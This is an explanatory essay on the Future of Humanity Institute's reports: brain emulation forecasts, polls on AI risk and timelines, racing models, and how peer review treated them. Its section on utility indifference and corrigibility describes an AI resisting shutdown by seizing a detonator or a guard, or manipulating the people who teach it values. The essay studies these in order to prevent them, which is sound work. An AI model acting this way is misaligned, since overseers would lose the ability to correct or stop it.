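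Sandberg warned readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the inputs were largely his own guesses. His model is still more useful than a single date, since a critic can change one guess and run it again. It also makes the roadmap's "before mid-century" look early, because emulation arrives after 2053 in three-quarters of the runs in which it succeeds.

The model also quantifies the danger of a sudden arrival. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. When hardware comes last, $1 million buys at most one emulation running at normal speed. When neuroscience or scanning comes last, the same money may buy thousands, and in some futures billions. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the most extreme cases, but even a thousand cheap copies of a skilled worker could change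 an economy abruptly.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also suggested, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first emulations would then come from more people.

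They thought much would depend on computer security. If owners can protect their computers, emulation looks comparatively safe, and publishing the methods and software openly would make it safer still. If thieves can easily take over computing power, emulation is more likely to destabilize international politics, and openness may make matters worse. They tentatively favored open research because they saw some reason to think computers could be made secure.

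### Where brain emulation stood in 2025

The field has remained small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, held another workshop on the subject in 2023. A group hosted by Carboncopies is now updating the 2008 roadmap and plans to publish some sections in refereed journals. On the web page for the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Sandberg calls that report the most useful quantitative update to the roadmap he has seen.

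Zanichelli and colleagues describe progress in five kinds of animal:

| Animal | Wiring mapped down to the synapse | Most neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system, several times | About half | Crawl realistically and respond to some sensations |
| Fruit fly | Whole adult brain | Tens of thousands | Predict the circuits behind feeding and grooming |
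| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain | Control eye position and follow moving patterns |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimeter, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million, or 1% | Reproduce some detailed circuits of the cortex |
| Human | 1 cubic millimeter, mostly uncorrected | A few tiny areas in patients | Run at full scale with greatly simplified neurons |

Mapping has become much cheaper. The original roundworm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 for recent work on zebrafish. But a mouse has 70 million neurons, so mapping its brain would still be expensive. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million. Having people correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons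 would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

Newer AI methods make far fewer of these mistakes, and Zanichelli and colleagues think this brings the cost of correction down to about the cost of imaging. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, the total cost would fall from billions of dollars to around half a billion.

Recording activity in a living brain is harder to scale up than studying a preserved one, because researchers can take years over a preserved brain but a living one has to survive the measurement. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at the same time, and the methods that cover the most neurons are usually too slow to catch individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, then using that knowledge to fill in what nobody can measure in mammals.

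### How the projections held up

The slower computing trend has proved more accurate than the faster one. The roadmap's figures imply that a project with $1 billion could reach 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2008 on the faster trend and in 2023 on the slower. Frontier, in Tennessee, officially became the first supercomputer to reach that speed in 2022, and it cost around $600 million.

The estimates of the computing power and memory needed to emulate a brain have held up reasonably well too. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a mouse has 0.1 percent as many synapses as a human, so emulating a mouse at level 4 would take about 10¹⁵ operations per second and 8 terabytes of memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse model with simple neurons needs around 10¹⁴ operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes. One of the latest graphics chips is fast enough for this but has only 288 gigabytes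 of memory, so holding the model would take four to seven chips. For mammal brains, memory and the speed of connections between chips now limit simulations more than processing power does.

Sandberg and Bostrom were too optimistic about mapping. They thought existing machines could produce a detailed map of the brain's connections "in the very near future". They also considered it potentially feasible in the near term to trace a circuit through 10 cubic millimeters of a cat's or monkey's visual cortex. Seventeen years later, researchers were still working toward mouse samples of that size.

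The roundworm is a harder test, because its wiring had already been mapped. John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram in 1986, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a model that can crawl but does not yet reproduce the worm's full behavior, such as finding food by smell and learning from experience. Newer models do somewhat better, but none completely emulates the worm, which has only 300 neurons.

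An experiment by Francesco Randi and colleagues helps to explain why. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 such signaling molecules. Models of larger animals mostly omit this signaling, and sensors can detect only a small fraction of the chemicals involved. Sandberg and Bostrom recognized that an emulation would need these signals but wrongly expected adding them to be a minor problem.

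The roadmap's final discussion named computing power and money for large scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold emulation back. Results since then fit better with its earlier warning about inferring function from structure. If the neuroscience is ready only after the hardware, human emulation is more likely to arrive when computers can already run many copies cheaply, which is the case in which Sandberg expected the least warning. Work on worms, flies and mice should still give some warning if someone is following it.

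None of this refutes the conditional prediction that human emulation could be possible before mid-century, which is still decades away. The Allen Institute, an American research center that contributed to the 2025 report, describes emulation of a human brain as "likely a few decades away". In *Everything and more*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) grants that popular theories of mind and well-funded brain mapping make optimism understandable, but thinks it may be misplaced.

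AI is the largest source of uncertainty in any forecast date for emulation. Sandberg's 2014 model has no separate term for AI that speeds up neuroscience, although the roadmap had raised the possibility. AI has already removed much of the human labor from tracing neurons. If it can also learn to predict what a synapse does from its appearance and the molecules it contains, emulation could arrive well before Sandberg's median of 2064. Training it would require data on neural activity, wiring and chemistry from the same animals, and very few such datasets exist.

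## The shorter technical reports: surveys, indifference and races

Most of the Future of Humanity Institute's technical reports were much shorter than the brain emulation roadmap. The institute's *Archived Papers* page lists 26 reports from 2008 to 2024, many of them too brief or technical for a journal. Four reports of five to twelve pages each deal with questions that Bostrom's articles left open. Two are polls on how likely disaster is and when human-level machines might arrive. The other two are a proposal for removing a machine's reason to resist destruction and a mathematical model of teams that neglect safety to finish first.

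### A poll on human extinction

In July 2008 the institute held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The topics on the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* event page include nuclear terrorism, pandemics, supernovas and nanotechnology. The organizers also handed out an informal questionnaire that asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers:

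| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
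| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

Respondents' median estimates were 5 percent for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and also 5 percent for it causing extinction, whereas for most causes they rated extinction much less likely than a billion deaths. They apparently thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

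The separate extinction medians add up to 16.6 percent, which is roughly consistent with the overall figure of 19 percent. This sum leaves out nuclear wars because the figure for all wars already covers them. Medians need not add up exactly, and participants also suggested dangers that were not on the list, such as a totalitarian world government and accidents in physics research.

Some advised governments not to fund technologies such as AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programs to make sure the right people developed the technologies first.

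Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They did not say how many people had answered, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If 20 people wrote 5 percent and 25 left the box empty because they thought the risk was zero, the published median would be 5 percent but the true median would be zero.

They also warned of two biases. People tend to give a higher total when a question splits a risk into parts, and they overestimate dangers that come to mind easily. Participants at a conference on catastrophes would have had many such dangers in mind. People who think these risks are negligible also had little reason to attend.

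The format of the question may matter even more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", it was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times smaller. Few people have a settled belief about the probability of extinction, so their answers may be partly a product of the poll itself.

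The poll was nevertheless one source of the 10 to 20 percent estimates that Bostrom called typical in 2013. The poll is reasonable evidence that some people who studied these dangers took them seriously, but weak evidence of how large they were.

### When might machines match people?

The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011. Sandberg recalls that the organizers circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* among attendees. They also ran another poll, which 35 people answered, about 41 percent of those present. *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), a post on Sandberg's blog, announced the results, and *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) gives the full account.

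The questionnaire defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. It asked by what year the chance of such a machine would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, assuming no global catastrophe stopped progress.

| Chance that the machine exists | Median year | Middle half of the answers |
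|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 2020 to 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 to 2080 |
| 90% | 2150 | 2100 to 2250 |

Two respondents thought it would never happen. The latest date anyone gave for a 50 percent chance was 3050.

Respondents assigned most of the probability for the consequences to "extremely good" and "extremely bad". Many individuals gave high probabilities to both extremes, so the pattern was not due to disagreement between optimists and pessimists. Respondents were divided on what the first such machine would be like. Of the 32 who answered, 8 expected something very close to a biological brain, 12 something substantially inspired by one, and 12 something completely artificial.

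One question asked about an upcoming match on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* between IBM's computer Watson and two human champions. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5 percent chance of winning, and it won. A single correct prediction is little evidence of anyone's skill at forecasting, especially over decades, but including a question that could soon be checked was a good idea.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought the poll's reliability was limited because the sample was small and self-selected, and some participants came in groups that probably shared views. Bostrom tried to improve on it with a larger survey, which he ran with Vincent Müller, who had joined the institute. They questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). This time the machine only had to "carry out most human professions at least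 as well as a typical human".

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance | Mean chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
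| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

The overall results depend heavily on who replied. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, a field that aims to build machines with broad human-like abilities, supplied 42 percent of the replies and pulled the combined median down to 2040. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or later. The two conference groups made up about two-thirds of the sample and were more worried than the other two groups, whose average estimate of the chance of a bad outcome was about 20 percent, compared with 31 percent for the whole sample.

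The median of 2075 also leaves out 28 people who said the chance would never reach 90 percent. Counting them as very late answers would make the median later. Because the definition was less demanding than in 2011, the change from 2050 to 2040 does not show that experts had become more optimistic.

Respondents also estimated the chance that machines, after reaching human level, would greatly surpass people in most professions. The median estimate was 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within 30 years. The most cited authors gave lower estimates of 5 and 50 percent.

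The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he told Müller and Bostrom. They pressed 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether other skeptics had stayed away, and got three more answers. Those answers didn't suggest that people who hadn't replied expected later dates, but three are too few to be sure.

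Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to measure opinion, not to make well-founded predictions. They still thought the answers were reason enough to study the risks of superintelligence before it arrived. That conclusion does not depend on an accurate arrival date, since even the less worried groups put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five.

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked nearly the same question about extinction, gave a median of about 50 percent. The surveys also differed in date and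 wording, but the tenfold gap suggests that estimates can depend heavily on who is asked.

### Making a machine indifferent

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to resist being turned off. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, looked for a way to remove that reason without understanding or replacing the machine's goals. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The threat may not work, because a very intelligent machine could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard.

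Armstrong's solution is to change the machine's utility function so that it expects the same value whether or not the explosives go off. Let u be the original function and X a random event with two outcomes. X = 1 sets off the explosives, and X = 0 does not. The new function v is:

- v = u, if X = 0 or if X never takes place;
- v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀), if X = 1.

E is the set of all possible worlds that share one particular history up to the moment of X. E₁ contains the worlds in E where X = 1, and E₀ contains those where X = 0. U is the average of u over a set of worlds, weighted by their probability.

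The correction cancels the difference between the two outcomes. In the worlds where X = 1, the average of v is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), the same as the average when X = 0. The machine therefore makes the same decisions before X however likely the explosion is, which is the theorem Armstrong proves. The report prints p − 1 instead of 1 − p once in this proof and once in the proof of a later result. This would make a probability negative, but both results hold once the slips are corrected.

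Suppose the machine has the goal of making paperclips and can make 100 if it survives. A quantum measurement has a 99 percent chance of setting off the explosives. The machine can cut the wire first, but this takes time, so it could then make only 90.

| | Value if X = 0 | Value if X = 1 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original function u** | | | |
| Leave the wire | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut the wire | 90 | 90 | 90 |
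| **New function v** | | | |
| Leave the wire | 100 | 0 − 0 + 100 = 100 | 100 |
| Cut the wire | 90 | 90 − 90 + 90 = 90 | 90 |

With u, the machine cuts the wire, but with v it leaves the wire alone, because cutting it would waste ten paperclips and gain nothing. Nobody had to tell the machine that explosions are good or define what counts as a betrayal.

But the machine is only indifferent, not cooperative. If the wire were in the way, so that cutting it let the machine make 101 paperclips, the machine would cut it.

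The machine also plans as if the explosives were certain to fail, because its expected value is always U(E₀). Suppose someone offers it a bet that adds one paperclip if X = 0 and destroys 1,000 existing paperclips if X = 1. The bet will almost certainly lose, but the correction makes up for the loss, so the machine values the bet at 101 paperclips and accepts. It would also ignore anything else that mattered only after an explosion, such as the safety of people nearby, even if its original goals included protecting them.

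Armstrong discusses several other difficulties:

- **The event has to be truly random.** If the machine finds out beforehand that X cannot be 0, the formula requires the average value of an impossible set of worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. He therefore recommends a quantum measurement. A guard's decision would be less suitable, because a clever machine might predict it.
- **Someone has to sort possible worlds by their history.** People probably couldn't do this, and letting the AI do it would be dangerous.
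- **The machine may rewrite itself.** Armstrong expects it to keep the correction if nothing makes the correction a disadvantage, but he warns that this is not guaranteed. It might also start to place more value on betrayal in situations where X never takes place.

The method also assumes that the machine has a utility function that its designers can read and edit. This assumption suited the systems Omohundro had in mind better than it suits language models, whose goals, if any, are not written down in one place.

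In "Corrigibility", a 2015 workshop paper, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky applied indifference to a shutdown button. They gave an imaginary machine one utility function for normal work and another for shutting down, and added a correction so that the machine would gain nothing by causing or preventing a press. As in earlier work on indifference, the machine behaved as if nobody would ever press the button, and it had no reason to keep the button working or to make sure that any machines it built would obey the button. The four concluded that the problem was still open.

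Armstrong also applied indifference to machines that learn their values from people. Such a machine may have a reason to manipulate its teachers, because its present values affect which future values it prefers. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) shows when this happens and describes an indifferent agent that avoids it. In "Safely interruptible agents" (2016), he and Laurent Orseau studied how people could interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

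### Racing to finish first

A method for making a machine safe helps only if its builders use it, and they may not if it slows them down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has five main quantities:

- **Number of teams (n).**
- **Capability (c).** Each team gets a random level between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
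- **Safety (s).** Each team chooses a level from 0, meaning no precautions, to 1, meaning complete safety.
- **Score.** This is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **Enmity (e).** A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

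The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Their choices depend on what they know.

Two bitter rivals, with e = 1 and μ = 2, both choose complete safety if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of them reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ 2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra chance ε of disaster. That is an expected loss of ε ÷ 2, so it gains nothing overall.

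If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. A weak team is unlikely to win if it is careful, so it has little to lose by being careless.

If both teams know everything, the stronger team sets its safety level equal to its lead in capability, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the capabilities are 1.6 and 1.2. The weaker team could drop all precautions and score 1.2, so the stronger team could lose if it set its safety level above 0.4.

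| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if they know nothing | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.2 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 1.9 and 0.2 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Information makes close races much more dangerous, because the leader learns that it has almost no margin for safety, but it makes lopsided races safer, because the leader learns that it has room to be careful. In this example, the added danger in close races is greater on average than the added safety in lopsided ones.

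The same formulas show how the other factors matter:

| Situation | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity e = 0.5 and the importance of skill μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

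The bottom row of the table contradicts the claim in the report's abstract that danger increases the more teams know. When rivalry is mild and cutting corners matters more than skill, it is safer for every team to know everything than for each to know only about itself. Armstrong and colleagues point this out in the text, but they find more generally that complete ignorance is safest.

Complete ignorance is hard to achieve, however. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought it resembled the situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that sell AI systems and compare them on public tests know much more. The report's practical advice is mostly to reduce enmity and the number of teams by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Secrecy might sometimes help, but it could also make trust harder to build.

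Three years later, the model appeared in the journal *AI & Society* as *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). The abstract is almost unchanged and still includes the sentence about information. The main addition is a closing claim that the results, if they persist in more realistic models, point to ways of making AI development safer. Oxford's archive record for the 2013 technical report lists its peer review status as "Reviewed (other)", without further explanation.

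Later researchers tried more realistic models. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2023) treats winning as a matter of probability. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager 2022), criticizes two assumptions in the original model. One is that the slightest lead guarantees victory, so that a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. If luck also plays a part, cutting corners brings a smaller advantage, and it is often safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

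The draft also questions the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, the risk rises, partly because weaker teams take fewer precautions and partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that weaker competitors take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and falling behind drove unsafe choices. Players in a game have far less at stake than companies or governments, but they may feel a similar pressure to catch up.

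By late 2026, economists regarded competitive underinvestment in safety as well known. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls it familiar and focuses on measuring its size. Interest in the subject had grown after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether rival companies could do this without government intervention. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, both race. When it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm has too much to lose. At intermediate levels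 of risk, either racing or restraint can last.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so breaking an informal truce becomes more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh therefore stress the importance of openness about what firms have developed internally. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once and can't respond to one another, so they can use information about a rival only to judge how careful they can be while still competing. When firms can respond, each can also use this information to check that the other is still holding back.

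## What refereed publication changed and what it did not

When the race model moved from a technical report to the journal *AI & Society*, its abstract kept a claim about information that some of the model's own results contradict. This is only one case, but it is a reason to ask what refereeing adds. Refereed publication gave Bostrom's three articles academic standing, and philosophers wrote careful replies to them, but it seems to have done much less to check the articles' numbers or sources.

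### Why some papers became reports

The table sets the three articles beside two of the technical reports.

| Text | Venue and length | Evidence of review | Main kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Astronomical Waste" (2003) | *Utilitas*, 7 pages | Thanks to five named readers | A moral argument with rough estimates |
| "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) | *Minds and Machines*, about 15 pages | Thanks to nine named readers and three anonymous referees | Two general theses about possible agents |
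| "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) | *Global Policy*, 17 pages | Thanks to 12 named readers; the journal had a policy of refereeing | A definition, a classification and a rule for setting priorities |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) | Technical report, 5 pages | None on record | Results of a poll |
| *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) | Technical report, 130 pages | Workshop participants commented on an early version | Engineering estimates |

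The Future of Humanity Institute said it issued papers as technical reports when they were too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interest for a journal. None of these reasons concerns quality. The five-page survey fits the first reason. The roadmap ran to 130 pages, which is too long for most journals.

The institute could not rely on reports alone, however. It faced early pressure to write papers that were "academically legible", as Sandberg puts it, partly from outside faculty members on the panels that appointed some of its staff. Besides its journal papers, the institute produced 43 other articles and book chapters and five books in about its first 20 months. Sandberg also quotes an online comment in which someone speaking for the institute worried that private donors might hold its less relevant, grant-funded work against it.

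### An invited paper with three referees

"The Superintelligent Will" has the fullest record of review. It began as a talk at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Vincent Müller organized in Thessaloniki on 3 and 4 October 2011. According to the conference website, PT-AI, Bostrom was one of ten invited speakers, alongside three keynote speakers. Their papers were to appear in *Minds and Machines*, and the rest in a separate book.

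When both volumes came out, the website carried congratulations to the authors "who made it through the two review stages". For the book, those stages were a long abstract and then the full paper. It is unclear from the website whether invited speakers also had to pass the first stage. The article's last note, where Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees, is better evidence of review. Their reports are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what they objected to or what he changed.

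The contents page of the special issue (Müller 2012, in *Theory and Philosophy of AI*) lists papers by only five of the 13 keynote and invited speakers. Referees may have rejected papers by some of the other eight, but those speakers may also have published elsewhere or never written up their talks.

Bostrom had ties to the conference's organizers. He sat on its large program committee and directed one of its sponsors, Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. Müller held a fellowship at Oxford, and Sandberg says that he joined the Future of Humanity Institute because of that same program. Such ties are common in small fields and need not be improper, but they make the invitation weak evidence that people outside Bostrom's circle wanted to hear the argument. The three referees are stronger evidence, though Müller, as guest editor, presumably chose them.

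In *Report for “The Reasoner”*, Müller (2011) described "a move towards respectability" for discussion of the "singularity", the point at which machines would surpass human intelligence. He wrote this two weeks after the conference, so the published article cannot have started the trend. In *Introduction*, Müller (2012) called the idea "now acceptable" and said it was central to two of the papers in the issue. As the conference organizer, he had some interest in saying so, but he was also well placed to notice, because the 52 speakers included many of the leading people in the field.

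The other paper was by Dreyfus, the critic who later refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. It came directly after Bostrom's article and attacked the "first step fallacy", the belief that if the first step toward intelligent machines succeeds, the remaining steps must be feasible too. This does not refute either of Bostrom's theses, because he described what a superintelligence might want and did not claim that anyone was close to building one. But the journal issue placed his argument within 30 pages of a well-known reason to doubt its urgency, which a technical report on an institute's website would not have done.

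### Two articles that mention no referees

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom thanks John Broome, Milan Ćirković, Roger Crisp, Robin Hanson and James Lenman for comments. The 2013 article lists 12 people. Neither list includes referees, but many authors don't thank them, so this is poor evidence that there were none.

The policy statements from *Utilitas* all date from after it published "Astronomical Waste" in 2003. In *A Letter from the Editor*, Miller (2017) introduced himself as the new editor and explained that he now received submissions without the author's name before deciding which to send to reviewers. Under a 2019 style sheet, authors must prepare submissions for blind review, in which referees don't know who wrote the paper. The journal accepted 18.8 percent of submissions in the year before its *Letter from the Editor* (2019). This evidence makes it likely that referees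 read "Astronomical Waste" in 2003, but does not establish it.

Two of the people Bostrom thanked, Crisp and Lenman, had connections to the journal. Miller names Crisp among its earlier editors, without giving dates, and a 2013 Cambridge University Press listing shows Crisp as an associate editor and Lenman on the editorial committee. Crisp also taught at Oxford, so he may have commented as an editor or as a colleague. Lenman had argued in 2002 that it hardly matters when humankind goes extinct, so at least one person who saw "Astronomical Waste" before it was published had good reason to resist its conclusion.

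*Utilitas* publishes mainly on utilitarianism and related views, including criticism of them. Its referees would be well qualified to judge whether Bostrom's conclusion follows for a utilitarian. Their approval would be weaker evidence that other philosophers should care. None of the three articles appeared in a general philosophy journal.

The evidence for the 2013 article dates from closer to its publication. In its *Editorial Statement* (2014), Global Policy promises "rigorous peer review" for scholarly articles and says that editorial board members act as referees. The journal printed Bostrom's paper as a research article, so it almost certainly went through this process. By 2019, according to Global Policy (2019), the print journal used double-blind review for research articles, meaning that authors and referees did not know each other's names.

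Anonymity would have been hard to preserve because the paper was already online under Bostrom's name. In December 2011, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Bostrom, “Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity”*, linked to the draft, called it excellent, and said Bostrom had substantially rewritten an earlier version. Any referee who searched for a distinctive phrase such as "maxipok" would have found the author.

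The drafts also show when the paper changed. In the abstract of the first version, *The concept of existential risk* (Bostrom, 2011), Bostrom promised to describe the theoretical and practical challenges that existential risks pose. In the rewrite, *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity* (Bostrom, 2011), he replaced this with the stronger claim that maxipok could guide action for utilitarian purposes. That passage is nearly identical in the journal, but the title changed from "the Most Important Task for Humanity" to "Global Priority" between the second draft and publication in February 2013.

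The claim did not become milder, although that change sounds like a retreat. A box on the first page of the published article says that one can make a moral case for ranking existential risk reduction above every other global public good. The change might have been an editor's idea, a referee's or Bostrom's own.

### Sources that no journal had refereed

All three articles rely in places on work that had not appeared in a journal. The most striking example is the figure of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer built around a star, which Bostrom used in 2003 and 2013. It comes from a manuscript by the futurist Robert Bradbury. On the first page of an early version, *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), Bradbury wrote that the work was unfinished and had not been peer reviewed: "Believe it or reference it only if you can convince yourself ..." Bostrom cited a later version, dated 2002.

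In 2003 Bostrom stated the figure in one sentence and cited Bradbury's manuscript in a note. He may well have convinced himself that the figure was right, but he did not show readers how. A referee for a journal of moral philosophy, like most readers, would probably have had to take the figure on trust.

How much this matters depends on which conclusion is at stake. Suppose Bradbury's figure was a trillion times too high:

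1. Each star would then power 10³⁰ operations per second instead of 10⁴².
2. The 10¹³ stars of the Virgo Supercluster would together supply 10⁴³.
3. At 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain, they could run 10²⁶ minds at once, down from 10³⁸.

That is still a thousand times more people than Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, which doesn't use Bradbury's figure. The preference for safety over speed doesn't depend on it either, because the number of possible lives cancels out of that comparison. The 2013 article also relies on the manuscript mainly for its largest estimate, which the same mistake would cut from 10⁵² lives to 10⁴⁰. The estimate for people on Earth would stay at 10¹⁶.

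The 2008 survey matters more in the later article, where it is one source for the estimates of existential risk that Bostrom called typical. A reader who saw "10–20 per cent" in a refereed journal could easily have thought it firmer than the result of an informal conference poll. Bostrom did warn in the same passage that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower.

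He relied less on the roadmap. In 2012 he cited it when he suggested that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, and in 2013 he cited it for the claim that a mature civilization could build emulations. Neither point depends on the roadmap's dates or its estimates of computing power.

One reason for these citations is that there was little else to cite. In a note to the 2013 article, Bostrom says that scholarly treatments of existential risk as such are rare, and he names four. His other sources include web pages, a blog post, a British government review and a government technical report dated 1946. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had ordered the secret study behind that report to find out whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Bostrom suggests that the report may be the first quantitative assessment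 of the risk of human extinction.

The line between refereed and unrefereed work was not always sharp. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks came out in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a self-described peer-reviewed journal. It began as the journal of an association he had co-founded, and another organization he helped found now publishes it. Conversely, Oxford's online archive lists the peer review status of the institute's own closing history as "Reviewed (other)", as it does for the 2013 report on races. Sandberg wrote that history partly from memory, with input from former colleagues, so the label evidently covers informal reading of that kind.

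### Mistakes that got through

The articles don't obviously contain fewer mistakes than the reports, though one would expect them to if referees had checked the arithmetic. The worst numerical error in any of these texts, a factor of ten billion, is in the 2013 article, while the roadmap and Armstrong's report on indifference contain smaller errors.

This comparison covers only a handful of errors, all of which appear in the published papers. It leaves out any that referees caught before publication. Friends had also read the articles before they went to press, so it is hard to say what the referees added. The race model is a clearer case because both versions are available and both contain the misleading sentence.

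The pattern fits what philosophy journals ask of referees, which is to judge whether an argument is cogent, new and worth answering. A mistake of ten billion in the 2013 article affected none of these. The sentence about races is less excusable, since anyone could have spotted the error by comparing the abstract with the results, without knowing any astronomy.

### Oxford's case to the national assessors

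British universities periodically submit evidence of their research to a national assessment that affects their funding. For the 2014 round, Oxford's philosophers included a case study of the wider influence of Bostrom's work on existential risk. *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, as the case study is titled, lists four publications and says that their quality "is evidenced in each case by the place of publication". It adds that the journals and publishers do not publish work below internationally recognized quality.

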